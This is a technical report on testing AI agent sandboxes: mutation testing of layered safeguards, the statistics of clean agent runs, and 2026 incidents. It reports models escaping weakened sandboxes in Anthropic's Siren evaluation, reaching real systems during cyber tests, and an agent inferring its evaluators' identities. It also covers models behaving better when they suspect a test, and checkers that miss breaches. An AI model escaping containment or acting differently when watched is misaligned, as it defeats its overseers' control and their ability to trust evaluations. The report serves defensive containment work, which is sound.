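The antidecomposition axiom states that a test set can be adequate for a program even though the inputs that reach one of its components are not adequate for that component. In the three-layer example, suppose the adequacy criterion requires tests to try every forbidden connection. A suite that does so is adequate for the sandbox as a whole. But the filter stops all of these connections before they reach the firewall, so the suite never tests whether the firewall would refuse them.

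The anticomposition axiom covers the opposite direction. There are programs P and Q, and a test set T, such that T is adequate for P and the outputs of P are adequate inputs for Q, yet T is not adequate for P followed by Q. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in code that translates easily to a sandbox. Suppose the first part of a filter decides to refuse a request if its address is unlisted or its protocol is forbidden. The second part blocks the request if the decision was to refuse and the filter is in enforcing mode. The team runs three tests:

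| Address unlisted | Protocol forbidden | Enforcing mode | Decision | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | No |
| No | No | Yes | Allow | No |

These tests achieve MC/DC for each part. For the first part, they cover an unlisted address alone, a forbidden protocol alone, and neither. For the second, they show that blocking requires both a refusal and enforcing mode. Yet no test shows a forbidden protocol being blocked, because the only test of the protocol rule ran outside enforcing mode. If somebody deleted that rule, the last column would stay the same, and a suite that checked only whether requests got through would still pass.

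Rosenblum objects that the axioms show only that such cases exist, not that they are usual. This criticism is fair for software in general, but in a layered sandbox the first example above is normal, because the outer layers are meant to receive nothing forbidden. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, also found that several properties of this kind depend on one another, which makes them questionable as a fundamental set, but the two examples above don't depend on the rest of the set.

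Rosenblum adds that a test set that is adequate for a component by itself can be inadequate for the way a larger program uses it. This matters for bought components. A firewall vendor may have tested every rule type, but with traffic unlike anything an agent's tools produce, so the vendor's report can't replace sending the sandbox's own probes to the firewall with the filter off.

### Two weakenings at once

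All the mutants so far contain one change. A mutant that combines several changes is called a higher-order mutant, and there are far too many to test them all. A team can make n(n − 1)/2 pairs from n single weakenings, so the 40 deletions in the invented sandbox give 780 pairs, and they also give 9,880 triples. If one run of the tests took five minutes, the single mutants would need 3 hours and 20 minutes, the pairs 65 hours, and the triples about 34 days.

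For ordinary programs, most of this work would be wasted, because a test that detects one of the changes usually detects the combination too. This is called the coupling effect. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) credits Jeff Offutt with experiments in which the vast majority of higher-order mutants behaved this way.

When two safeguards each block the same action, deleting either one leaves the action blocked, so an end-to-end test still passes. The test fails only when both are deleted. With three safeguards, it fails only when all three are deleted. A good result on combined weakenings therefore shows that the suite would detect the loss of the last working safeguard, much as a positive control does, but not that it would detect the loss of one while others still work.

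Some pairs of changes are harder to detect than either change alone. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which one change sends a program down the wrong branch and another inverts the answer. Two of three tests catch each change by itself, but only one catches the combination. A filter rule could have a similar problem if one edit reversed its condition and another its verdict, because the two mistakes would cancel out for many requests.

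Wong and colleagues searched small and medium-sized programs for every combination of code changes that is caught only by tests that also catch each change on its own. Most of these combinations had fewer than four changes, usually within the same method or class. The changes affected only arithmetic, comparisons and logical connectors, so the pattern may not hold for sandboxes, but it suggests starting with pairs of edits within one rule or configuration file. Two other kinds of pairs are usually worth testing before the rest: those that remove both layers of protection from the same action, and those that one event could plausibly cause together, such as an update that resets two safeguards.

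### When layers fail together

The usual argument for layering safeguards is that their failure rates multiply. Suppose each of three layers misses 1% of forbidden actions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this calculation needs correcting wherever the layers don't fail independently.

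Reliability engineers often make the correction with a beta factor, β, the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause affecting all the layers. If q is each layer's failure rate and n is the number of layers, then roughly

P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01, n = 3 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0000007. The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the figure for independent layers. Almost all the risk is in the first term, so a fourth layer with the same shared causes would barely reduce it, but halving β would cut it by about half.

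Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far the misses of real checks on agents' actions are from being independent. The checks were tested on 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that should have been blocked. One check matched the text of each action against 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those two judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

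Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers, ln(P)/ln(g), where P is the rate at which all the layers miss together and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1, when Yang counted passing an action to a human as a miss.

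Improving one layer may also add nothing to the combined safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, yet they caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. Yang warns that independence was not proved even for the rules, and that no attacker was adapting to the checks. Even an independent layer can perform poorly, and the rules missed 53% of one set of actions outside their intended scope.

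Safeguards from different suppliers can share mistakes too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the versions failed together more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three that voted.

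A sandbox's written policy is also a specification. The invented policy doesn't mention IPv6, so two teams that built a filter and a firewall from it could both leave IPv6 open. Shared code has a similar effect. Shaw found that comparing two policy engines missed faults in the code they shared.

Testing each layer alone won't find faults that weaken several layers at once, because only one layer changes at a time. The team should also list what the layers share, such as allow-lists, name lookups, administrator accounts and update systems, and make a mutant for each. A wrong entry in a shared allow-list weakens every layer that reads the list, so an ordinary end-to-end probe can detect the error if it tries the address in that entry.

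### Does a masked weakening matter?

A masked weakening is harmless on the day of the test, because the sandbox still refuses the action. A team with limited time should therefore first repair holes that an agent could use immediately.

The owners still count the lost layer as protection. Suppose each of two independent layers has a 1% chance of breaking unnoticed in any month. If nobody tests them separately, each has a 21% chance of being broken after two years (1 − 0.99²⁴), and the chance that both are broken is 4.6%. If the team tests each layer every month and repairs any that fail, the sandbox opens only if both break in the same month. The chance of that over two years is about 0.24%, roughly a nineteenth of the chance without separate tests.

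The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes the same view of reactor protection systems. Under the design criteria it applies, these systems must be redundant and testable while in service (criterion 21), and their redundant channels must be independent of each other (criterion 22).

The objection does hold for a layer that nobody relies on. A filter rule may exist only to give a clearer error message before the firewall blocks the request. The team can then leave the mutant alive and record that decision, but it should stop counting the rule as a layer of defence.

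### The invented suite: 38 of 38

Each of the eight masked refusals in the invented sandbox has one backup, so MC/DC requires testing each action under three settings: both off, only the backup on, and only the first refusal on. The team already has results for the first two. It ran the probes with both off as positive controls. In the mutation runs, it deleted the first refusal and left the backup in place, so each surviving mutant also showed that the backup works.

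The only case left to test is the first refusal without its backup. In the closed virtual machine, the team switches off the backup for each action and runs the probe again. All eight probes pass, which shows for the first time that each of these refusals can block its action on its own. The team then deletes each refusal while its backup is still off. All eight probes fail, which kills the last eight mutants.

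The eight new tests bring the suite to 74 tests and the mutation score to 38 / (40 − 2), or 100%. The score still excludes the two tool rules whose deletion changes nothing, and the team has recorded why. The team also reports the end-to-end score of 30 out of 38, because the eight new tests run only on a copy of the sandbox with a backup switched off. If somebody deletes one of those refusals from the real sandbox, the other 66 tests will still pass, and the team won't notice until it copies the current configuration and tests the layers separately again.

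## Working out what clean runs by an agent prove

The invented suite's coverage and mutation score come entirely from scripted tests. The other ten tests are agent runs, in which the team found no breach. Ten clean runs are much weaker evidence about the sandbox than ten passing probes, though a manager may well find them the most convincing part of the suite because they resemble real use more than any probe does. How much weaker depends on how often an agent would use a leak if one existed.

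### Four things that must happen before a run fails

Suppose the sandbox has a leak, meaning it lets through some action it should refuse. A scripted probe aimed at the leak tries that action every time. An agent run reveals the leak only if the agent looks for a way past its limits, finds this one, uses it, and is seen doing so. Many agents never look, because they can finish the task without leaving the workspace.

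If p is the chance that one run reveals the leak, then

p = P(looks) × P(finds, if it looks) × P(uses, if it finds) × P(seen, if it uses)

With made-up values of 0.5 for each of the first three and 0.8 for the last, p is 0.1, so nine runs in ten would be clean even though the sandbox leaks.

People easily overestimate the last factor. After its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each run, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in a January run that had looked clean for about seven months.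 Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### What each kind of test can find

| | Scripted probe | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the forbidden action | Every time | Only if the agent happens to |
| Leaks it can reveal | Those that somebody wrote a probe for | Any that the agent finds and uses, listed or not |
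| Result when repeated | Nearly always the same | Varies |
| Meaning of a pass | The sandbox refused this action | Nobody noticed a breach during this task |
| Meaning of a confirmed failure | The sandbox allows this action | The sandbox allows this action |

The second row shows the advantage of agent runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. A probe would have caught this only if somebody had decided beforehand that the sandbox should hide those facts and had thought of the ways they might leak.

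Agent runs are weaker evidence than probes only when they pass. A failed run is as informative as a failed probe, and sometimes more so, because it can reveal a refusal point missing from the list.

### Runs in sandboxes with known holes

Measuring how often agents use a leak requires testing them in sandboxes that leak. Anthropic has done this with an evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the setup: a model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish.

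Anthropic's Siren test has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that every model faces the same fixed scenarios, and that none gives the model permission to leave. Six Claude models were tested without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news article, that the weakened sandboxes ran inside a hardened outer one.

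The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Siren also measures misaligned use, a narrower outcome in which a model uses what it finds in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The newest models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, while an older model, Mythos 5, did it in 25.8%.

Faisal reports that models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, named the type of sandbox and listed six rules. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. One of the rules was to stop and say so if the task needed something the model had not been given. Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings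 about the consequences of failure lowered it by at most 6 points.

Siren measures how models behave, but its results also indicate how sensitive agent runs are to holes in a sandbox. This is a small inference from the results, not one of the paper's findings. Every sandbox in Siren has a hole, so every run in which the model stays inside failed to reveal one. If the newest models' runs had been used as containment tests, 68% to 79% of them would have passed.

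The comparison is rough because the models all come from one company and Siren's scenarios tempt them to leave. Without that temptation, agents with ordinary tasks probably reveal leaks less often. An agent asked to look for holes should reveal them more often.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a leak exists and each run reveals it with probability p, one run stays clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them all stay clean with probability

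(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this has to be 0.05 or less, so the team needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to rates like those in Siren, assuming that whoever checks the runs notices every breach:

| p | Comparable rate in Siren | Chance that ten runs all miss the leak | Runs needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Newest models reaching outside, highest | 2.1% | 8 |
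| 0.25 | Newest models reaching outside, near the middle | 5.6% | 11 |
| 0.08 | The same, cut by 68% | 43% | 36 |
| 0.02 | Newest models with the rules stated | 82% | 149 |
| 0.006 | Misaligned use by the newest models, lowest | 94% | 498 |

If each run has a probability p = 0.25 of exposing a leak, ten clean runs are fairly good evidence that there isn't one. But a few sentences of instructions to the agent can lower p to 0.02, and then ten runs miss the leak 82% of the time. Instructions that improve the agent's behaviour therefore also make it a poorer test of the sandbox.

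The last row concerns the oracle. If the person checking the runs counts only misaligned use as a breach, and ignores runs in which the agent reached outside but did little there, the team may need hundreds of runs to find a leak it could have found in a dozen.

A new model can have the same effect as new instructions. Faisal mentions a separate escape evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 only 3.1%. At those rates, a team would need 7 runs with the older model and 96 with the newer one for the same chance of detection. If the team upgrades the model but still does only ten runs, the test suite becomes much less sensitive, even though nobody has edited a test.

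If an agent hardly ever uses a leak, the agent and sandbox together are hardly ever dangerous in the conditions of the test. But the sandbox is there for when the agent behaves differently, perhaps because of a new model, a changed prompt or a malicious instruction in a file it reads. A team that cites its clean runs to show both that the agent behaves well and that the sandbox holds has counted the same evidence twice. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that better prompts can't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws.

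A team that wants agent runs to test the sandbox should try to raise p. It can choose tasks that are hard to finish inside the workspace, or tell the agent to look for gaps, running it inside the closed outer sandbox used for positive controls. The team needs to keep these runs separate from runs with the normal prompt, which measure something else.

### Why an average rate misleads

The calculation so far treats p as one number, but a rate from Siren is an average over many scenarios and 26 kinds of weakness. Some leaks are easy to find by accident, while others are of a kind that a particular agent never tries.

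Suppose an agent uses half of all possible leaks with probability 0.5 per run and never uses the other half. The average is 0.25, which seemed to give ten runs a 5.6% chance of missing a leak. The real chance is

½ × 0.5¹⁰ + ½ × 1 = 0.0005 + 0.5 ≈ 50%

Ten runs reveal nearly every leak of the first type, but even a hundred would reveal none of the second. If a leak remains after ten clean runs, there is about a 99.9% chance that it is of the second type.

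This example is extreme, but the error always goes in the same direction. Whenever p varies between leaks, the true chance of missing one in two or more runs is higher than the formula gives for the average p. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality, since (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p.)

If a task never calls for a network connection, fifty runs of it may never test the network filter. A team that can do only fifty runs will usually learn more by spreading them across fifty tasks, or across two or three models, than by repeating one task. The team also needs scripted probes to find leaks that no agent tries.

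### Which rate the rule of three bounds

Medical researchers face a similar question when they give a drug to n patients and none has a particular side effect. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised a quick answer called the rule of three. Under this rule, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

It follows from the formula above. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs is the one at which they would occur 5% of the time:

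(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. For 100 clean runs, the bound is 3%. For ten, this approximation gives 30%, while the exact solution is 26%.

Here r is the rate of noticed breaches per run for this agent, prompt, sandbox and mix of tasks. It is easy to confuse with three other rates.

The actual breach rate may be higher than the bound because the checker can miss breaches. If the checker detects only 80% of staged breaches, the team should divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 26% to 32%.

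The breach rate in real use may also be higher, because the tasks, the prompt or the model will differ. Even if nothing differs, a small rate can mean many breaches. A company with 300 clean runs can put the upper bound on the rate at 1%, but if its agents then do 10,000 runs a month, the evidence is still compatible with up to 100 breaches a month.

The third is the chance that the sandbox has a leak, which the rule doesn't bound. If the agent never uses a particular leak, r is zero and the runs will stay clean even though the leak exists.

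### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so even a tight bound on r may not hold outside the test. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a short blog commentary on Siren, Anthropic itself raised the possibility that the newer models are more cautious because they suspect a test. The commentary is secondhand, but other evidence makes the concern plausible.

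Models often suspect that they are being tested. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports an audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the evaluation company Apollo Research. The model voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor. Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed those choices.

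In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task on which models often cheat and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and cheating on a task is not the same as leaving a sandbox. But if the use of leaks also fell from 34% of runs to 7%, a team would need 42 runs instead of 8 to have a 95% chance of finding a leak.

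Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. 新智元 quotes the company as saying that Claude took everything it first encountered to be part of the simulation. A model that believes nothing outside its environment is real may be more willing to leave it. So a team can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real agents always behave somewhat worse than tested ones.

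More runs don't help if the agent suspects it is being tested, because the same suspicion affects every run. Making the tasks look more ordinary helps somewhat. 新智元 also describes an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model showed awareness of being tested in 77% to 95% of cases when the test contained an obvious safety conflict, and in 25% to 67% when a similar test looked like everyday engineering or research. Records of real work can also provide evidence, if somebody checks them for breaches as carefully as the test runs. Scripted probes don't have the problem of suspicion.

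### When a test with random results has killed a mutant

So far, this report has counted a mutant as killed if one test failed because of the weakening. Researchers who test neural networks had to change that definition, because training the same network twice gives slightly different results. A mutant may score a little lower than the original just because of random variation in training.

Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella proposed statistical killing as the solution in 2020. The tester produces several copies of the original and several of the mutant, measures each one, and counts the mutant as killed only if the difference between the two sets of measurements is large enough to matter and its p-value is low enough. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect.

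DeepCrime, a 2021 tool that inserts faults modelled on real ones into the training of neural networks, adopted this definition. By default, it trains the original network and each mutant 20 times, according to *DeepMetis* (2021), which describes a tool for creating inputs that kill the mutants DeepCrime's tests miss. *MuFF* (2025) uses the same definition but alters networks after training.

A yes-or-no verdict can still depend on luck. In 2023, Florian Tambon, Foutse Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol pointed out that a different set of 20 training runs may reverse it. Their method, probabilistic mutation testing, estimates how likely the tests are to kill the mutant, and so shows which cases are borderline.

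For agent runs, the natural measurement is how many contain a breach. Suppose a team does 20 runs in the original sandbox, with no breach, and 20 in a mutant. By a standard comparison of two proportions (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level), the mutant counts as killed if at least five of its runs contain a breach. If each run in the mutant has a 25% chance of a breach, the mutant will be killed only 59% of the time.

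The team can do much better by investigating each breach. A sound refusal point refuses every time, so one forbidden action is enough to kill the mutant if the team can show that it went through the weakened rule. The chance of seeing at least one such action in 20 runs is 99.7%. Statistical killing suits noisier measurements, such as the number of alarms from an unreliable monitor, a suspicion score from a model that reads the transcripts, or the pass rates of the customer-service agents that Yadav damaged.

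Survival is harder to establish than a kill. If none of ten runs reveals a mutant, the team should record "not killed in ten runs" along with the bound of 26%, because an eleventh run might kill it. Testing mutants with agents also takes far more machine time than testing them with probes. Giving each of the invented sandbox's 40 mutants a 95% chance of detection would take 440 runs at p = 0.25 and 5,960 at p = 0.02. At half an hour per run, that is 220 hours in the first case and about four months in the second. It makes more sense to test the list of mutants with probes and keep agents for a few weakenings that probes can't easily reach.

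### The invented suite: ten clean runs

The team that runs the invented sandbox goes back to its ten agent runs. In all ten, the agent received the normal prompt, which states the sandbox's rules, and ordinary programming tasks.

The safeguards' logs contain refusals in only two of the ten runs, at three of the 40 refusal points. In the other eight runs, the agent did nothing that a safeguard had to refuse. The runs were close to vacuous passes for the remaining 37 refusal points, where the logs show no refusals.

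It then checks how well it would have noticed a breach. A script carries out ten staged breaches with the safeguards off. The program that checks the runs reports eight but misses two changes to files outside the workspace, because it reads only the network and process logs.

The team has never measured how often its agent uses leaks, so it takes 0.02 from Siren as a rough guess. With a checker that detects 80% of breaches, p is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, so there was an 85% chance that all ten runs would be clean even with a leak.

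Suppose the team had believed, before these runs, that there was a 10% chance of a leak. Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

The runs barely changed the figure. With an agent that uses leaks a quarter of the time, the same ten results and the same checker would have brought it down to 1.2%.

The team extends the checker to cover files, and the checker then reports all ten staged breaches. The team keeps the agent runs in the suite because they show that an agent can do its work in the sandbox and because they might reveal something unexpected, but it stops adding them to the other passes. It now reports that all 64 scripted tests passed and, separately, that no breach was noticed in ten agent runs, which is compatible with a breach in up to about a quarter of such runs.

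## Testing the environment that actually runs, and testing it again

A mutation score measures how well the tests detect when the sandbox they run on has been weakened. The hypothetical team measured its score on copies of its sandbox in a closed virtual machine, but its agents run in a different environment, and those tests can't detect a fault that exists only there.

In the notation used earlier, a pass is a fact o(t, p) about one particular sandbox p. If the agent works in a slightly different sandbox q, the team has to run t on q to learn o(t, q). Whatever makes q weaker than p is in effect an untested mutant. An adequate suite might well kill that mutant, but only if the team runs it on q.

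### How the tested and deployed sandboxes come to differ

| The tests ran on | The agent works in | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The template | A copy launched from it | A launch option connects the copy to an extra network |
| One host | Another host | The other host has no firewall, so a layer is missing |
| The team's own infrastructure | A supplier's infrastructure | The supplier's network settings replace the team's |
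| Last month's configuration | Today's configuration | Somebody added an address to the allow-list for one task and left it there |

A team can catch many of these differences with a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the configuration and changes if any part of it does. It should cover the rules in effect, the launch options, and the versions of the sandbox software and the host's kernel. If the deployed sandbox has the same fingerprint as the one tested, the test results still apply as far as those settings are concerned. Otherwise, the team needs to run the tests again.

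But a fingerprint covers only what the team can read, which usually excludes a cloud provider's router or a supplier's firewall. A probe doesn't have this limit, because the result of a connection attempt depends on every device along the route, including those the team doesn't know about.

### Internet access that nobody intended

The misconfiguration that Anthropic reported in July 2026 was in environments that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access.

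Neither company knew about the misconfiguration, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between them. The earliest of these runs was in April, but the fourth incident, which that search missed, dates from January, so models were reaching the internet about six months before anybody noticed.

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models gained access to a real website during a test that Irregular meant to keep offline. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* adds that Google confirmed a similar case from May. According to the same article, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests, that the company corrected this the same day, and that it had been under time pressure.

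The gap in that search also came from a mistaken belief about the configuration. The search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have obtained internet access, but a set of runs it left out turned out to have access too. The later scan of about 481 million transcripts also included training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A team can make the same mistake if it chooses sandboxes to test from its own list of connected ones. Launch logs or a cloud provider's bills are a better guide, because they record where agents actually ran.

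The published accounts don't establish that the incidents were a case of good tests run in the wrong place. Neither Anthropic in July nor OpenAI in August said which containment tests, if any, either company had run on these environments beforehand. There may have been no test suite, a suite without a network probe, or a suite that ran on a different copy of the environment. Anthropic said that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped surface the problem sooner. That is plausible, since one attempt to contact a listening server from the right machine should have connected, and a containment test fails when the connection succeeds.

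### Internet access that was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar-looking incident in the same month, but with a different cause. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's, and none of them escaped from its sandbox.

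| | Irregular's environment | AISI's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | Open |
| Actual internet access | Open | Open |
| What the prompt told the agent | That it had no internet access | Which simulated networks were in scope, but not how it could use the internet |
| Result of a probe that tries to reach the internet | Fails, and reveals the mistake | No such probe, because the policy permits the connection |
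| What needed correcting | The configuration | The policy |

Even a perfect containment suite could have passed in AISI's environment, because the sandbox allowed what its policy permitted and the mistake was in the specification, s. AISI explains that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A new model is therefore a reason to review what the sandbox permits, even if no safeguard has changed and every scripted test would give the same result.

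### What the organisations changed

Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to its testing environment, according to OpenAI. It is also preparing a white paper on running such evaluations safely.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber evaluations, moved the high-risk internal ones to stronger isolation, and deployed a classifier that blocks an action and ends the task if a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It asks outside evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. It also wants prompts to instruct the model ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, since those descriptions may be false, as they were in these incidents.

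The problem extended beyond one supplier. Anthropic also checked its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none led to a compromise of outside systems.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how AISI designs evaluations and their environments. Internet access used to be the default in these exercises, but AISI now requires a justification for it.

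OpenAI strengthened the containment of its own training and evaluation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes using the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in the boundaries. Under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, frontier training has no live internet access, the strongest models test the containment continually, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

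An emergency stop can break unnoticed, like any other safeguard. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), tells organisations to test their shutdown procedures.

Many of these changes are forms of monitoring, which can limit the damage after an agent goes out of bounds. A containment test can find an open connection before any agent uses it.

### Four routine checks

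A team can keep its test results current with four checks:

1. At the start of every run, a script runs a few quick probes, each with a positive control. The agent starts only if all of them give the expected result.
2. After every change, the team runs the full scripted suite on the deployed sandbox.
3. Before a change to the sandbox or its tests takes effect, a script runs the suite on the mutants and rejects the change if the mutation score is below a set minimum.
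4. An alarm goes off if the number of refusal points in the deployed sandbox changes.

The start-of-run check resembles Anthropic's advice to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The other three come from ordinary software practice and from Hill's work on the evidence verifier.

**Start-of-run probes** have to be quick, so they can't cover every rule, but one or two for each group of safeguards will catch large faults, such as open internet access or a filter that never started. They should run in the sandbox the agent is about to use, and from every machine where the agent will be able to run commands. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the misconfiguration affected machines that the models accessed during the evaluation, so a probe from somewhere else might have passed.

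The team can run the positive control in a twin sandbox, launched from the same template but with no agent in it, because nobody should switch off the safeguards in a sandbox that is about to receive an agent. The twin's filter allows one extra address, which belongs to a listening server that the team runs on the public internet. The probe sends the server one random code from the twin and a different one from the agent's sandbox. Only the twin's code should arrive. If it doesn't, either the probe or the server is broken, and the run has to wait. The probe uses new codes each time so that nobody mistakes an old record for a current one.

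The configuration can also change during a run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. For runs that long, the team can repeat the probes about every hour and compare the fingerprint at the end with the one at the start.

If a supplier runs the sandbox, the developer can provide the probes and keep control of the listening server. The developer then doesn't have to rely on the supplier's report to know whether a forbidden request got out. It can also withhold access to the model until the checks pass.

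**Retest triggers.** Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The sandbox's template, rules or launch options | All scripted tests |
| A host's operating system, firewall or network | All scripted tests, on that host |
| A new tool or program for the agent | All scripted tests, after updating the list of refusal points |
| A new supplier, or a change by an existing one | All scripted tests, on the supplier's infrastructure |
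| A new model or system prompt | The agent runs, and a review of what the policy permits |
| A newly discovered weakness | All scripted tests, including a new one for that weakness |
| A month with no known change | All scripted tests |

The monthly test is for changes that nobody told the team about, such as an automatic update by a cloud provider.

The team can test all 40 of the invented sandbox's mutants overnight. A percentage alone is a weak threshold. With 38 mutants counted in the score, a minimum score of 95% allows one to survive, and that one might break the rule that protects the host's access keys. The script should also keep a list of the mutants the suite has killed and reject any change that lets one of them survive.

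**Any change in the number of refusal points should set off the alarm.** Suppose somebody deletes a network rule along with the probe that tests it. The sandbox now has 39 refusal points, so the script makes 39 mutants. After the two exclusions, the suite kills 37 out of 37, and the score is still 100%. The alarm catches the deletion because the number of refusal points has fallen. (Hill's score rose for a related reason, when merging four refusals shortened the list.) An increase matters because a new refusal may not have a test yet. The script should also compare the refusal points' identifiers, in case somebody removes one rule and adds another.

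### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A team with limited time has to choose between running its tests more often and improving them. Engineers who maintain emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants face the same choice. A valve that closes only in an emergency can jam without anyone noticing, just as a filter rule can disappear without affecting an agent that never tries the action it blocks. So the engineers check the valve at regular intervals, a practice called proof testing.

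A proof test may miss some faults. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, define its coverage as the probability that it reveals a hidden dangerous fault, given that the fault is present. A standard formula, used in practice alongside the international safety standard IEC 61508, combines this coverage with the time between tests. In the form given by Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, with simpler symbols, it is

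average undetected exposure ≈ λCT/2 + λ(1 − C)L/2

where λ is the rate at which faults appear, C is the share of faults that the tests detect, T is the time between tests, and L is the service life, after which somebody replaces or completely overhauls the equipment. The result is the average share of the time during which an undetected fault is present.

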